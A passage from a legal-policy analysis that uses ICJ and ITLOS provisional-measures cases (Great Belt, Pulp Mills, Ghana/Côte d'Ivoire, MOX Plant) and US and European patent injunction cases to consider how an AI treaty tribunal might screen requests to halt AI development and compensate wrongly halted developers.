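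In September 1992 Denmark agreed to pay Finland a sum usually given as 90 million kroner, and Finland dropped the case, so the judges never decided whether Finland was right. The bridge opened in 1998. Denmark had good reason to pay a little to remove even a small risk to a project that cost billions of dollars, so the payment does not show that Finland would have won. A requester can therefore profit without obtaining a halt or proving its claim, and the payoff expression leaves out this gain. Finland's interest in the strait was genuine, but a rival could file in the hope of a similar payment.

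### Proceeding at one's own risk

Finland also feared that every contract Denmark signed would make the bridge harder to change. Denmark gave it reason to by arguing that, even if it lost, it should owe only damages, because altering the bridge would be too onerous. The court would not rule out a judgment that the works "must not be continued or must be modified or dismantled". It let Denmark decide whether to keep building, delay or redesign the bridge, but said that nothing Denmark did during the case could improve its legal position.

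This principle leaves the decision to the party that knows most about the project. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $200 million, and undoing the work after losing the case would cost it $1 billion. The developer should pause if it thinks its chance of losing is above 20 percent, because 20 percent of $1 billion is $200 million. The calculation does not use the requester's estimate of harm, so a rival gains nothing by exaggerating it.

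The calculation changes if the developer doubts that the court would make it undo the work. If judges order this in only one of every ten cases that a target loses, the expected cost of carrying on is at most $100 million, and the developer will carry on even when it is certain to lose. The principle also does not address irreversible steps that a developer takes before the judgment, such as publishing a model's weights.

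### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The court applied the same principle 15 years later. Uruguay had authorized the Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Botnia to each build a pulp mill on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms part of its border with Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, each country had to notify and consult the other, through a joint river commission, about works that might affect the water. Argentina complained that Uruguay had ignored this procedure. It also feared for the fish, since 90 percent of the catch in the shared part of the river came from the areas the mills would affect. In May 2006 Argentina asked the court to suspend the permits and the building work until judgment.

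In July 2006, the ICJ refused by 14 votes to 1 to halt construction of the mills in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. The judges saw no evidence that the construction itself would do irreparable damage, and pollution was not imminent because neither mill would operate before August 2007. They could address any breach of the consultation rules by Uruguay in the final judgment. They repeated the warning from the Great Belt case and told Uruguay that it "necessarily bears all risks" of a later ruling against the mills.

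Argentina cited an independent study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that the companies had asked for finance, and said the study had found serious unanswered questions. Uruguay replied that the mills would meet strict European standards and pollute much less than many mills operating in Argentina. Argentina could still have been sincerely worried about two large new mills upstream of its beaches and fisheries, even if it held them to a stricter standard than its own old mills, as Uruguay's comparison suggests.

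The case also bears on whether AI developers will pause voluntarily. In March 2006 Uruguay's president asked both companies to suspend work, and ENCE stopped for 90 days. Argentina then asked the court to prolong ENCE's suspension, and its lawyers told the judges that the president had already accepted the principle of suspension. This did not persuade the court. But a target has a reason not to offer a goodwill pause if it expects its opponent to use the pause to argue for a compulsory one. An AI treaty could remove that reason by barring a party that requests a halt from citing a voluntary pause as evidence that a halt is needed or that the target could withstand one.

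Uruguay told the court that suspending construction would very probably endanger both mill projects. They were the largest foreign investment in the country's history, and the news service NotiSur put their total at $1.8 billion. Uruguay expected the finished mills to have an economic impact of more than $350 million a year, about 2 percent of its GDP. The court issued its final judgment 45 months after refusing to halt construction, so a halt lasting until then would have postponed roughly $1.3 billion of economic activity.

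That figure is probably too high. It rests on an estimate by the target, which had as much reason to exaggerate as any requester. Economic activity is also not the same as profit, and a mill that opens late can still earn most of its money. Maljean-Dubois and Richard report in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that the sponsors of ENCE's mill announced in September 2006 that they were abandoning it, so from then on a halt would have affected only Orion. Still, if Botnia had also given up, Uruguay would have permanently lost its largest investment because of an unproven claim.

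In its final judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the river commission while the companies planned the mills, but had not breached its environmental duties by authorizing Orion. The court also rejected Argentina's argument that the treaty forbade construction while the lawsuit was pending. A halt in 2006 would therefore have stopped lawful building work for almost four years to prevent environmental damage that Argentina did not prove.

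According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Argentina received only a declaration that the procedural breach had occurred, which the court considered a sufficient remedy. *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, by Maljean-Dubois and Richard, criticises the court for artificially separating procedure from substance, which left Argentina with no other compensation. A dissenting opinion said that proper consultation might have led Uruguay to choose a better site.

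The critics have a point, and it weakens the own-risk principle. The court had told Uruguay that it bore all the risks, but when Uruguay lost on procedure, it suffered only some embarrassment. Suppose an AI treaty required developers to consult an oversight body before certain training runs. If judges refused to halt a run that began without consultation, and later only declared a breach, a developer in a hurry would lose little by skipping the consultation.

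### A blockade instead of a court order

In November 2006, Uruguay asked the court to order Argentina to clear the road to the Fray Bentos bridge, which normally carried 91 percent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina. Groups of Argentine citizens had blocked the road to make Uruguay stop building the Orion mill, and they planned to stay for at least three months. Uruguay accused Argentina of tolerating the blockade to force the halt that the judges had refused in July. Argentina denied encouraging the protesters and said its policy was to persuade rather than repress them. It also called the request an abuse, because a tribunal of the regional trade bloc Mercosur had already ruled on roadblocks.

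In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2007), the ICJ again refused by 14 to 1. Both times the only dissenter was the judge the unsuccessful requester had chosen for the case. The majority thought the blockade posed no imminent risk to the rights at stake, because work was continuing on the Orion mill, which Argentina said was 70 percent complete. The judges did not examine the hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism losses that Uruguay had predicted, because they did not see how those losses endangered its rights under the river treaty.

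Oddly, this reasoning meant that Uruguay's determination to keep building helped defeat its request, while a government that had given in to the blockade could have shown much clearer harm to its right to build. The court did not need to reach this result. *Declaration of Judge Buergenthal* argues that the court has the power to stop a party from using coercion outside the courtroom to undermine a pending case, even if the coercion is unrelated to the rights in dispute. An AI tribunal would need that power. Without it, a state that failed to get an order against a foreign AI program could try to force a halt by cutting off the program's supply of chips, and the target would have no remedy unless it stopped work.

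### Oil wells off Ghana

Côte d'Ivoire had more success in 2015. It disagreed with Ghana about their maritime boundary, and companies licensed by Ghana were already looking for oil in the triangle that both countries claimed. The oil company Tullow was developing the largest project there, TEN. The two governments agreed to put the boundary dispute to a special five-member chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). In February 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to make Ghana suspend all oil exploration and production in the triangle and grant no new permits.

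In the French text of ITLOS's *Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary in the Atlantic Ocean (Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire)* (2015), Ghana argues that both countries had respected the same line for decades and that Côte d'Ivoire had only recently claimed anything beyond it. Côte d'Ivoire replies that it has the right to decide which companies explore its seabed and on what terms. The chamber finds Côte d'Ivoire's rights at least plausible.

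On 25 April, the chamber unanimously barred new drilling but let work continue where drilling had already taken place, according to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015). New wells permanently change the seabed, and no payment could restore it if the area turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire. Stopping existing work would have cost Ghana and its licensees a great deal, and neglected equipment might have polluted the sea. The judges called a total suspension an "undue burden" on Ghana, so they weighed the harm to the target, which the ICJ's usual conditions do not require.

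The distinction protected most of the existing investment. Euro-Petrole's *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015) includes Tullow's statement that it had already drilled all ten wells it needed to begin production at TEN, and that the project remained on schedule. A tribunal could draw a similar line for an AI program by forbidding irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights, while letting training and testing continue. A rival that mainly wanted delay would gain much less from such an order than from a complete halt. The line is harder to draw where the training itself is the alleged danger.

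Ghana waited 29 months for a judgment that gave it most of what it wanted. The chamber drew the boundary along the equidistance line, whose points are equally far from both coasts, and the law firm Fietta notes that it found no reason to adjust that line. According to ITLOS (2017), the judges held unanimously that Ghana had violated neither Côte d'Ivoire's sovereign rights nor the 2015 order. But they rejected Ghana's argument that Côte d'Ivoire had lost the right to object to the line, according to the CML-CMI Database. Although Côte d'Ivoire largely lost, the dispute needed a judge to settle it.

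### Who paid for the delay

The best-documented loss connected with the drilling ban involves a rig called West Leo, which Tullow had hired from the drilling company Seadrill. The UK P&I Club's *QCR Autumn 2018* (2018) puts the rate at $600,000 a day. In December 2016 Tullow ended the contract early, citing a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control. Seadrill sued in London and won about $254 million, according to CMS Law-Now's *Drilling down into termination for force majeure* (2018). The Irish Times' *Tullow Oil to pay $140m following row over contract for rig* (2018) gives the lower figure of $140 million for Tullow, apparently because its partners owed part of the money.

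Part of the $254 million bill would probably have arisen without any order from the tribunal. According to the official summary, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018), the clause required the force majeure event to be the only effective cause of the failure to perform. The ban on new drilling counted as such an event, but Bracewell's *Offshore Africa and Force Majeure* identifies a second cause that did not, the rejection of a drilling plan. The judge also found that Tullow had not made reasonable efforts to get round the problem.

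The case does show that an interim order between two governments can affect a contract between two companies that were not parties to the boundary dispute. The tribunal's order did not settle which company should pay for an idle rig, so they needed a separate lawsuit to decide that. A halt to an AI program would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since developers commit to data centres, chips and electricity years in advance.

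Côte d'Ivoire compensated neither Ghana nor the companies for the 29 months without new wells. The chamber told each state to pay its own legal costs and did not make Côte d'Ivoire promise to cover Ghana's losses. In its final submission, Ghana had asked the judges only to reject the requests.

In 1991 Finland asked the ICJ to halt work on Denmark's bridge. Denmark asked the court, if it granted the halt, to require Finland to promise compensation for "any and all losses" from complying, should Finland lose on the merits. National courts often demand such a promise from a requester. The ICJ refused the halt, so it never ruled on Denmark's request, and its order is not a precedent for or against such promises between states. The court's statute lets it preserve the rights of either party, and that power seems wide enough to protect the target of a request in this way.

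States have accepted a similar liability elsewhere. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects piracy or certain other offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss. The sums are small compared with those at stake in an oil field or an AI program, but the rule shows that governments can agree to pay for an honest mistake.

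Liability for every day of delay might have deterred Côte d'Ivoire from asking the chamber to stop Ghana drilling in waters that Côte d'Ivoire sincerely believed were its own. A narrower rule could make the requester pay only if its claim had no reasonable basis. That would have protected Côte d'Ivoire, whose rights the chamber considered plausible, but Ghana would still have received nothing. Alternatively, a fund to which all treaty members contribute could compensate the target without deterring honest requesters. It would not deter a rival either, because the rival would pay only a small part of the damage it caused.

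### Information instead of a halt

In two other cases ITLOS looked for a less burdensome way to protect the requester. In *MOX Plant* (2001) Ireland asked it to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. In *Land Reclamation* (2003) Malaysia asked it to stop Singapore from extending its coastline in the waters between the two countries. A separate arbitral tribunal would decide each dispute, so ITLOS had to consider only what might happen before that tribunal could act.

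The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did not order either halt. In *MOX Plant*, the judges saw no urgent need for one in the short period before an arbitral tribunal was formed to hear the case. They did order Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and work out measures against pollution. In *Land Reclamation*, they ordered Malaysia and Singapore to exchange information regularly and to appoint a group of independent experts to study the effects of Singapore's works within a year. They also told Singapore not to build in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

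The second order worked well. Singapore continued its project, the experts delivered their report, and the governments settled the case in 2005, with Singapore agreeing to redesign part of its new shoreline. *MOX Plant* ended without any tribunal ruling on whether the plant endangered the Irish Sea. The European Court of Justice held in 2006 that Ireland should have used the European Union's own procedures, and Ireland withdrew its claim.

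An exchange of information can be a fair compromise because it addresses the main weakness of interim proceedings, the judges' lack of information. It also burdens the target much less than a halt. The requester can come back with evidence if the exchange reveals a real danger, and has less reason to continue if it doesn't. The target can also make the offer itself. When the ICJ declined to order anything further against Uruguay in 2006, it took note of Uruguay's proposal to monitor the mills' environmental effects jointly with Argentina.

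A rival, however, may be seeking a halt mainly to get the information. In the earlier invented example, a request with no chance of winning a halt was still worth $15 million to the rival. If a tribunal refuses the halt but orders twice as much disclosure, the request's value rises to $35 million. Judges may grant disclosure more readily than a halt because disclosure looks harmless, so the weakest requests might benefit most.

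Ireland's dispute with the United Kingdom shows how closely safety information and commercial information can be connected. In a parallel arbitration under a treaty on the North-East Atlantic, Ireland demanded the full text of consultants' reports on the economic case for the plant. The British government had removed figures it considered commercially confidential, and the arbitrators ruled against Ireland in 2003. Ireland had no competing factory and reasonably wanted to test the British claim that the plant's economic benefits justified its risks. But a country with its own nuclear fuel industry could have made the same request, and its companies would have found the figures very useful.

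The orders suggest some ways to make information less valuable to a rival. The exchange in *MOX Plant* concerned consequences for the Irish Sea, not the plant's customers or prices. In *Land Reclamation*, independent experts assessed the effects, rather than either government's engineers. In the Ghana case, Côte d'Ivoire had claimed an exclusive right to confidential information about its natural resources, and the chamber ordered Ghana to make sure that nobody used unpublished exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. That clause protected the requester, but a tribunal could use the same clause to protect a target that has had to disclose its files.

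Independent experts look like the safest of these options for an AI program. A tribunal can forbid a rival to use what it learns about a competitor's training methods, but a violation would be hard to prove because engineers cannot forget what they have seen. Experts could instead examine the model and its test results on the developer's premises and report only whether it had crossed the red line. The drawback is that the requester would have to trust the experts, since it would receive only a yes or no about a secret model. Malaysia and Singapore, by contrast, could each follow the science of tides and sediment well enough to check what the experts told them.

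## Preliminary injunctions in American patent cases

American patent suits often involve companies that sell competing products, whereas Finland was not promoting a rival bridge when it sued Denmark. There are enough of these suits for researchers to compile statistics on who asks for an interim halt and what happens next.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from using an invention. If a judge grants a preliminary injunction, the accused company has to stop selling the product until trial, which may be two years away. It still has to pay its staff during that time, while its customers buy from someone else and some customers never come back. If the company wins at trial, the product may be obsolete by then.

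The threat of a preliminary injunction can be enough to force a settlement. Suppose a patent owner has a 30 percent chance of winning $10 million at trial for past sales, and defending the suit would cost the target $2 million. The target should pay up to $5 million to settle (0.3 × 10 + 2). If the owner also requests an injunction that has a 40 percent chance of being granted and would cost the target $1 million a month for 24 months, the target's expected loss rises by $9.6 million (0.4 × 24). The target should then pay up to $14.6 million, even though the patent claim is no stronger.

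The maker of the BlackBerry was in a similar position, although the injunction it feared was permanent. In March 2006 it paid $612.5 million to settle with NTP, which owned patents on wireless email, because it could not risk a shutdown while it waited for the US Patent Office to finish re-examining those patents. Examiners there had been rejecting them.

### Do stronger companies ask more often?

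A halt is an even greater threat to a target that is short of money. If the company in the example must borrow $20 million to survive a two-year halt, it will owe about $2 million in interest at 5 percent a year and about $11 million at 25 percent. Given the 40 percent chance of a halt, a company with good credit should pay up to $15.4 million to settle, and a company with poor credit up to $19.1 million. A requester that can borrow cheaply can exploit this difference.

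The economists Jean Lanjouw and Josh Lerner examined in their 1996 working paper, *Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, whether established companies request preliminary injunctions as a form of predation, to damage financially weaker firms instead of just protecting their inventions. Their model in that version rested on differences in litigation costs. A request adds an expensive early round to the lawsuit, so the side with lower costs has more reason to make one.

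They tested the idea on 252 patent suits, looking at both sides' finances and whether the patent owner had requested a preliminary injunction. They controlled for the nature of the dispute, because some disputes call for an early halt whoever brings them, and rich companies might simply get into different kinds of dispute. The evidence was consistent with predation.

*Tilting the Table?* (Lanjouw and Lerner, 2001) used a sample of the same size but now attributed the requests to differences in the cost of finance, as in the borrowing example. Its summary no longer mentioned predation and described the patterns in the data as "generally consistent" with the model. The more cautious wording seems right, since in the model cheap finance can make a request worthwhile even if the requester does not want to ruin anyone.

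Strong companies might request more halts against weak ones for at least three innocent reasons. Most importantly, a weak company may be unable to pay damages. That makes the harm irreparable, so an honest patent owner has a better legal case for a halt against a target close to bankruptcy. Second, a request is expensive and usually requires a bond, so poor patent owners may go without a halt even when they deserve one. Finally, an established company is more likely to have market share that a newcomer's launch could take.

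Each of these would produce much the same correlation as predation, and all of them could be true at once. Predation of this kind would not require a sham claim, meaning one that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, because a doubtful claim would be enough. The study could also understate the problem, because its sample includes only filed suits and so omits cases where the threat of a halt made a small company give in before there was a lawsuit.

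The finding still matters for AI because it shows that the ability to bear delay is related to who asks for a halt, as the payoff expression would suggest. It does not show how many of the patent owners who asked for a halt had a bad claim, or how many knew it.

### eBay and the higher bar

American courts later made injunctions harder to get, which gives some evidence of how requesters respond to stricter screening. The change began with permanent injunctions, which judges issue after the patent owner has won. MercExchange had a patent on an electronic marketplace and tried to license it to eBay, but the companies could not agree on terms. A jury found for MercExchange. The trial judge refused an injunction, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed him. Its rule was that a winning patent owner gets an injunction except in unusual circumstances.

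In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. A patent owner now had to show that it had suffered irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. The court also rejected the opposite rule, which would deny injunctions to every owner willing to license its patent. In a concurrence that three other justices joined, Justice Anthony Kennedy said he thought the threat of an injunction gave "undue leverage" to companies that exist mainly to collect licence fees.

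Two years after *eBay*, the Navy sonar case *Winter* made preliminary injunctions harder to get by requiring irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. Judges had previously presumed irreparable harm if a patent owner made a strong enough showing that the patent was valid and that the target infringed it. In 2011 the Federal Circuit confirmed that *eBay* had ended this presumption. A judge can now refuse a patent owner's request as soon as either likely success or irreparable harm is missing, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware has explained.

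### What happened to requests

Acri (2024), in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, collected all 1,759 patent cases filed in the federal trial courts between 2000 and 2023 in which someone requested a preliminary or permanent injunction. She sorted the requesters into operating companies, which make products, and non-practising entities, which own patents without making anything. The second group includes universities and individual inventors as well as the licensing companies that critics call patent trolls.

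Before *eBay*, operating companies requested a preliminary injunction in about 2.4 percent of all patent cases each year. Afterwards they did so in about 1.1 percent, a relative fall of 53.2 percent. The rate for non-practising entities fell by 48.4 percent, from about 0.35 to 0.18 percent. Acri had not expected this, because *eBay* concerned permanent injunctions. She attributes it to patent owners seeing that the legal environment had changed and no longer making requests that weren't worth the cost.

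*eBay* probably does not explain the whole decline. The later period also includes *Winter* and a 2011 law that made it harder to sue many companies in one case. Patent owners then had to file more cases to sue the same number of defendants, which lowers the percentage of cases with a request even if nobody's behaviour changes. Acri had meant to use preliminary injunctions as a comparison group for permanent ones, but requests for both fell by statistically indistinguishable amounts, so either *eBay* affected both or something else did.

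Her counts allow a check that does not depend on the total number of patent cases. They also show how judges handled the requests for preliminary injunctions.

| | Cases filed before *eBay* (2000 to May 2006) | Cases filed after *eBay* (to 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 461 | 757 |
| Granted | 169 | 415 |
| Refused | 292 | 342 |
| Share granted | 37% | 55% |
| Requests per year | 72 | 43 |

The later period is almost three times as long, so the number of requests per year fell by about 40 percent. Splitting lawsuits cannot explain the fall, since it would raise the number. Most of the fall was in requests that judges refused, which went from about 46 a year to 19, while successful requests went from about 27 a year to 24. This fits Acri's finding that the share of patent cases in which judges granted a preliminary injunction did not change significantly.

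A higher bar seems to have discouraged mainly the requests that would have failed anyway, which is encouraging for anyone designing a screen for AI halts. In the payoff expression, a weak requester does not file when s rises, so neither the court nor the target spends anything on the request.

The evidence on grants is mixed, however. When Acri controlled for the court and for measures of patent quality, she found that the chance of a grant was about six percentage points lower after *eBay*, for preliminary and permanent injunctions combined. Those regressions covered only 1,301 of the cases. Some of the later grants may also come from suits against anonymous online sellers, who seldom defend themselves, and unopposed requests give little evidence of how well judges screen.

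### The cost to owners with good claims

The main objection to the higher bar is that it weakens patent owners with valid claims. Acri argues that an infringer that does not expect an injunction has little reason to negotiate in good faith, or at all, because it can use the invention, wait for the lawsuit and pay whatever a judge decides. Critics call this predatory infringement. A patent is also worth less if its owner cannot, in practice, sell the right to exclude others. Acri points out that American universities used to grant similar numbers of exclusive and non-exclusive licences, but since *eBay* non-exclusive licences have increased greatly while exclusive ones have stayed flat.

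The licensing figures could have other causes, such as a shift towards software, and the Hudson Institute, a think tank that has published criticism of *eBay*, helped to fund the study. But the logic is sound, and counting requests cannot refute it, since the table omits owners who never ask because the infringer knows a halt is unlikely.

In a recent case, Collision Communications won a $445 million verdict against Samsung over smartphone technology and asked the judge to stop the infringing sales. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Dodges Injunction Bid in $445 Million Patent Dispute* (2026), the judge accepted that the continuing infringement was irreparable harm but refused the injunction, partly because Collision had not identified the hardship it would face without one. Patent owners who seek an injunction before trial must expect to fail more often than those who, like Collision,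 have already proved their case. The US Justice Department and the Patent Office had told the court that non-practising owners may deserve injunctions too, but ip fray (2026) saw no sign that this influenced the judge.

For AI, the larger worry is that the test favours competitors, who may want the target out of the market, over requesters who want a fee. Patent owners usually prove irreparable harm by showing that they compete with the target and are losing customers to it. One study that Acri cites found that after *eBay*, judges granted permanent injunctions to 16 percent of non-practising entities that asked and 80 percent of other patent owners. Lichtman's proposal would reverse that preference, because it counts the requester's own gain from a wrongful halt as a reason to refuse.

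This makes sense in patent law, which exists partly to protect a company from competitors who copy it, but it would be a bad rule for AI red lines. A charity worried about a dangerous model would lose no market share if the model were released, so under this test the developer's closest competitor would find it easier to get a halt than the charity.

A patent holder does not always win a preliminary injunction just because it competes with the company it is suing. In *Seakeeper Inc. v. Dometic Corporation* (2025), a maker of gyroscopes that steady boats asked the US District Court for the District of Delaware to stop another maker from launching a similar product. The judge refused both a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Radian Withdraws Injunction Bid in Samsung Patent Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Radian Memory Systems withdrew its request to block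 some of Samsung's storage drives because of new sworn testimony from Samsung, the last of which it had received that same day. Giving the target a chance to produce evidence before any halt can therefore screen out some requests by itself.

### Apple and the Galaxy Tab

Apple sued Samsung, a direct rival in tablets, in California in April 2011. It said the Galaxy Tab 10.1 copied its patented design for a thin rectangular tablet with rounded corners, and in July it asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Lucy Koh thought Samsung probably did infringe the patent and that Apple would probably suffer irreparable harm. But she denied the injunction in December because she had serious doubts about whether the design was new enough to deserve a patent.

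The Federal Circuit rejected her doubts in May 2012 and sent the question back to her. On 26 June she banned American sales of the tablet until trial and ordered Apple to post a $2.6 million bond in case the ban turned out to be wrongful.

The case soon went to trial. On 24 August a jury found that Samsung had infringed several other Apple patents and awarded Apple more than $1 billion, but it also found that the Galaxy Tab 10.1 did not infringe the design patent, which was the only basis for the ban. Samsung had already appealed against the injunction, and Koh thought she had no power to lift it while the appeal was pending. The Federal Circuit returned the case to her, and she lifted the ban on 1 October, 97 days after imposing it. She kept the bond until she had dealt with the remaining arguments about the verdict.

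Apple's request was not an abuse. Three appeals judges had found that Koh was wrong to doubt the patent, and the jury found that the same tablet infringed some of Apple's software patents, which Apple argued was a reason to continue the ban. But the case shows how wrong an early prediction can be, even after a year of careful litigation by well-funded parties. Koh had twice concluded that Samsung probably infringed the design.

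The ban did Samsung less damage because it came almost a year after Apple's request, when Samsung was already selling a successor, the Galaxy Tab 2. An AI model can also be out of date within a year, so a tribunal that took this long to consider a halt would often be ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced. Ruling within days would mean relying on far less evidence than Koh had.

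Apple's $2.6 million bond was small for companies of this size, at about $27,000 for each day of the ban. In American federal courts, a wrongly halted company can usually recover no more than the bond, whereas some European countries make the requester liable for the whole loss. The prospect of paying compensation would therefore hardly have affected Apple's decision to request the ban.

Bond amounts can vary widely. Three days after banning the tablet, Koh banned a Samsung phone, the Galaxy Nexus, in a separate suit over other patents and set the bond at about $95.6 million. The Federal Circuit suspended the phone ban within days and overturned it in October because Apple had not shown that customers bought the phone for the patented search feature. By the middle of that month, Apple had lost both bans against its main competitor.

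### Attempts to stop AI hardware

Patent owners have since tried to stop sales of the machines that train and run AI models. In September 2024, Xockets, a Texas start-up that owns patents on data processing units, sued Nvidia and Microsoft. These chips move data between servers so that the main processors do not have to. In its *First Amended Complaint for Violation of Federal Antitrust Laws and Patent Infringement* (2024), Xockets accuses the defendants of stealing technology it had presented and alleges that Nvidia and Microsoft formed a buyers' cartel by negotiating only through RPX, a company that manages patent risks for its members.

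Xockets asked for a preliminary injunction that would have blocked sales of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest AI chip. A halt would have been very expensive. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators and expected Blackwell to bring in billions of dollars in its first quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Robert Cote, a Xockets board member, denied that the company was a patent troll and said it wanted "a portion of that benefit". The injunction would give Xockets time to negotiate a licence or find a buyer.

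That openly describes a halt as a bargaining tool. Xockets may still have believed its claim, since a company with a good patent would also want to be paid. But if the aim is a licence fee, money can make up for the harm, and under *eBay* and *Winter* that is a strong reason to refuse an injunction. Nvidia also told the court that Xockets had tried for years to sell its patents without success and could not show that they were worth anything, according to MLex's *Nvidia tells US court Xockets' injunction request in antitrust suit invalidated* (2024).

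MLex's *Effects of injunction against Nvidia, Microsoft, RPX in US antitrust case* reports that the judge was also concerned that an injunction requested to protect competition might harm it. Blackwell went on sale regardless. In May 2026 Xockets brought its patent claims to the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports, and added Amazon as a target. The USITC (2026) opened an investigation in June without ruling on the merits. MLex's *Xockets patent, antitrust suit against Microsoft, others stayed during USITC case* (2026) reports that in July the Texas judge paused the original lawsuit until the agency has finished.

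The import ban that Xockets now wants would come after a finding that someone broke the law, so it is not an interim halt. It is still relevant because the *eBay* test does not bind the Commission, and a stricter standard in one forum encourages requesters to look for one without it. An AI treaty that screened requests carefully would not help much if a rival could go to a national agency instead.

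In October 2024 ParTec, a Munich company that designs supercomputers, chose to sue Nvidia in Europe, at the Unified Patent Court, which handles patent cases for 18 EU countries. Klos (2026) reports that ParTec has brought three suits there against Nvidia and that its chief executive, Bernhard Frohwitter, previously founded the patent company IPCom. In the first suit to reach judgment, ParTec and its licensee asked for a ban on supplying Nvidia's DGX AI servers in 17 countries and for monthly figures on Nvidia's sales, prices, costs and profits. Any competitor would have wanted those figures, but the claimants would have received them only after winning.

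On 11 March 2026 the Unified Patent Court (2026) dismissed the suit against Nvidia over ParTec's patent. The patent covers a way of dividing a computing task among different processors, then dividing it again using information about how the first round went. The judges found that the scheduling software on Nvidia's machines moves work around for other reasons, such as users' quotas, priorities and which processors are free. Each side paid its own costs, as they had agreed.

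ParTec has appealed, and Frohwitter wants to use the appeal to target newer chips, including Blackwell. He told Klos that Nvidia keeps exactly how its processors work confidential, so ParTec could not prove its case until Nvidia published more about them. Someone who suspects that an unreleased AI model has crossed a red line would face the same difficulty and would have no marketing material to use as evidence. According to ip fray (2026), another of the suits against Nvidia was due for trial in September 2026, and Microsoft settled a separate American suit by ParTec shortly before trial.

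ParTec did ask for a true interim halt in a related case. In June 2026 it asked the court's Düsseldorf division to ban Lenovo servers containing Nvidia's newer chips, without hearing Lenovo first, and to order products seized, including those on offer in public tenders. The Unified Patent Court (2026) refused within a week. The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that the patent was valid and that Lenovo infringed it, but ParTec had said almost nothing specific about its harm. It gave no figures for its market share and no evidence that Lenovo's servers were much cheaper, and Lenovo had already been competing with it using an earlier product. Exclusion from the market would have hurt Lenovo more than these vague losses hurt ParTec. The court ordered ParTec to pay the costs but allowed it to appeal.

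This screening put almost no burden on Lenovo, which did not have to stop selling, reveal anything or even reply. It worked because a requester can document lost market share from its own records. Someone who fears that a competitor's AI model will escape human control has no such records, so a tribunal could not simply reject every request that lacked figures.

Neither Xockets nor ParTec competes directly with Nvidia as Samsung did with Apple. Xockets wants a licence fee or a buyer. ParTec designs supercomputers and told the Düsseldorf judges that it competes with Lenovo, but it does not sell AI chips. ip fray's *ParTec expands supercomputer patent enforcement campaign* (2026) also lists suits against Google, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A company that sues much of an industry over the same technology is probably seeking fees rather than trying to help one competitor.

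A real rival could take over such a claim, however. In its motion to dismiss the cartel allegations, Nvidia (2024) pointed out that a competitor such as Google could seek an exclusive licence to the Xockets patents to gain an advantage over Microsoft. It noted that the lead inventor already worked at Google and that Intel's chief technology officer had been a founding investor in Xockets. Nvidia was showing that there were plenty of other possible buyers, and it did not accuse either company of being behind the suit. Even so, a tribunal cannot rule out a rival's involvement just by looking at the name on the request.

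## Compensation when an injunction proves wrong

Disputes over medicines are a good test of whether compensation discourages unjustified requests, because the companies usually compete directly and the sums are large. When a medicine's patent protection is about to end or looks weak, other companies prepare generics, cheaper copies with the same active ingredient. An injunction keeps these off the market until trial, so the original maker can keep charging a monopoly price. If the court then finds the patent invalid, the generic company has lost sales it could lawfully have made.

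### Three designs of liability

In American federal courts, the bond usually caps what a target can recover for a wrongful halt. The judge therefore sets the requester's maximum liability when the evidence is thinnest, and Apple's bond for the Galaxy Tab ban shows how small that amount can be. The law professor Thomas Cotter notes in his blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2024) that some other countries may let the target recover more than the security the requester posted.

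English and Australian judges ask for an undertaking in damages, which usually has no cap. The standard wording, quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v Sanofi* (2024), commits the requester to paying whatever compensation the court considers just to anyone "adversely affected" by the injunction, including people who are not parties to the lawsuit.

In Germany and Finland, the requester is liable by law and does not have to promise compensation. JUVE Patent explains that under the Finnish rule, a company that obtained an interim measure owes compensation if the right behind it turns out to be invalid. The judge can reduce the sum if the target enabled the damage or failed to limit it.

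| Design | Who pays | How much | Must the target show fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bond | The requester, or the company that guaranteed its bond | Proven loss, usually up to the amount of the bond | No |
| English or Australian undertaking | The requester | Proven loss that the court considers it just to compensate, with no fixed ceiling | No |
| German or Finnish liability | The requester | Proven loss, minus any part for which the target was responsible | No |

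A requester that believed in its patent can therefore owe as much as one that knew the patent was weak. In all three systems, the target must still prove that the halt caused its loss.

### Bayer v. Richter

Article 9(7) of a 2004 European Union directive sets a common minimum. National courts must have the power to order "appropriate compensation" if they lift an interim measure or later find no infringement. A Hungarian dispute raised the question of whether they must use that power.

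Bayer applied for a Hungarian patent on a contraceptive in 2000. Richter began selling competing contraceptives in November 2009, and Exeltis followed in October 2010, the month Bayer received its patent. A Budapest court refused Bayer's first request for an injunction but granted a second, and from 8 August 2011 neither company could put its products on the market. An appeal court set the bans aside seven or eight weeks later because of procedural defects. The courts eventually held the patent invalid, and Richter and Exeltis asked Bayer to pay for their losses.

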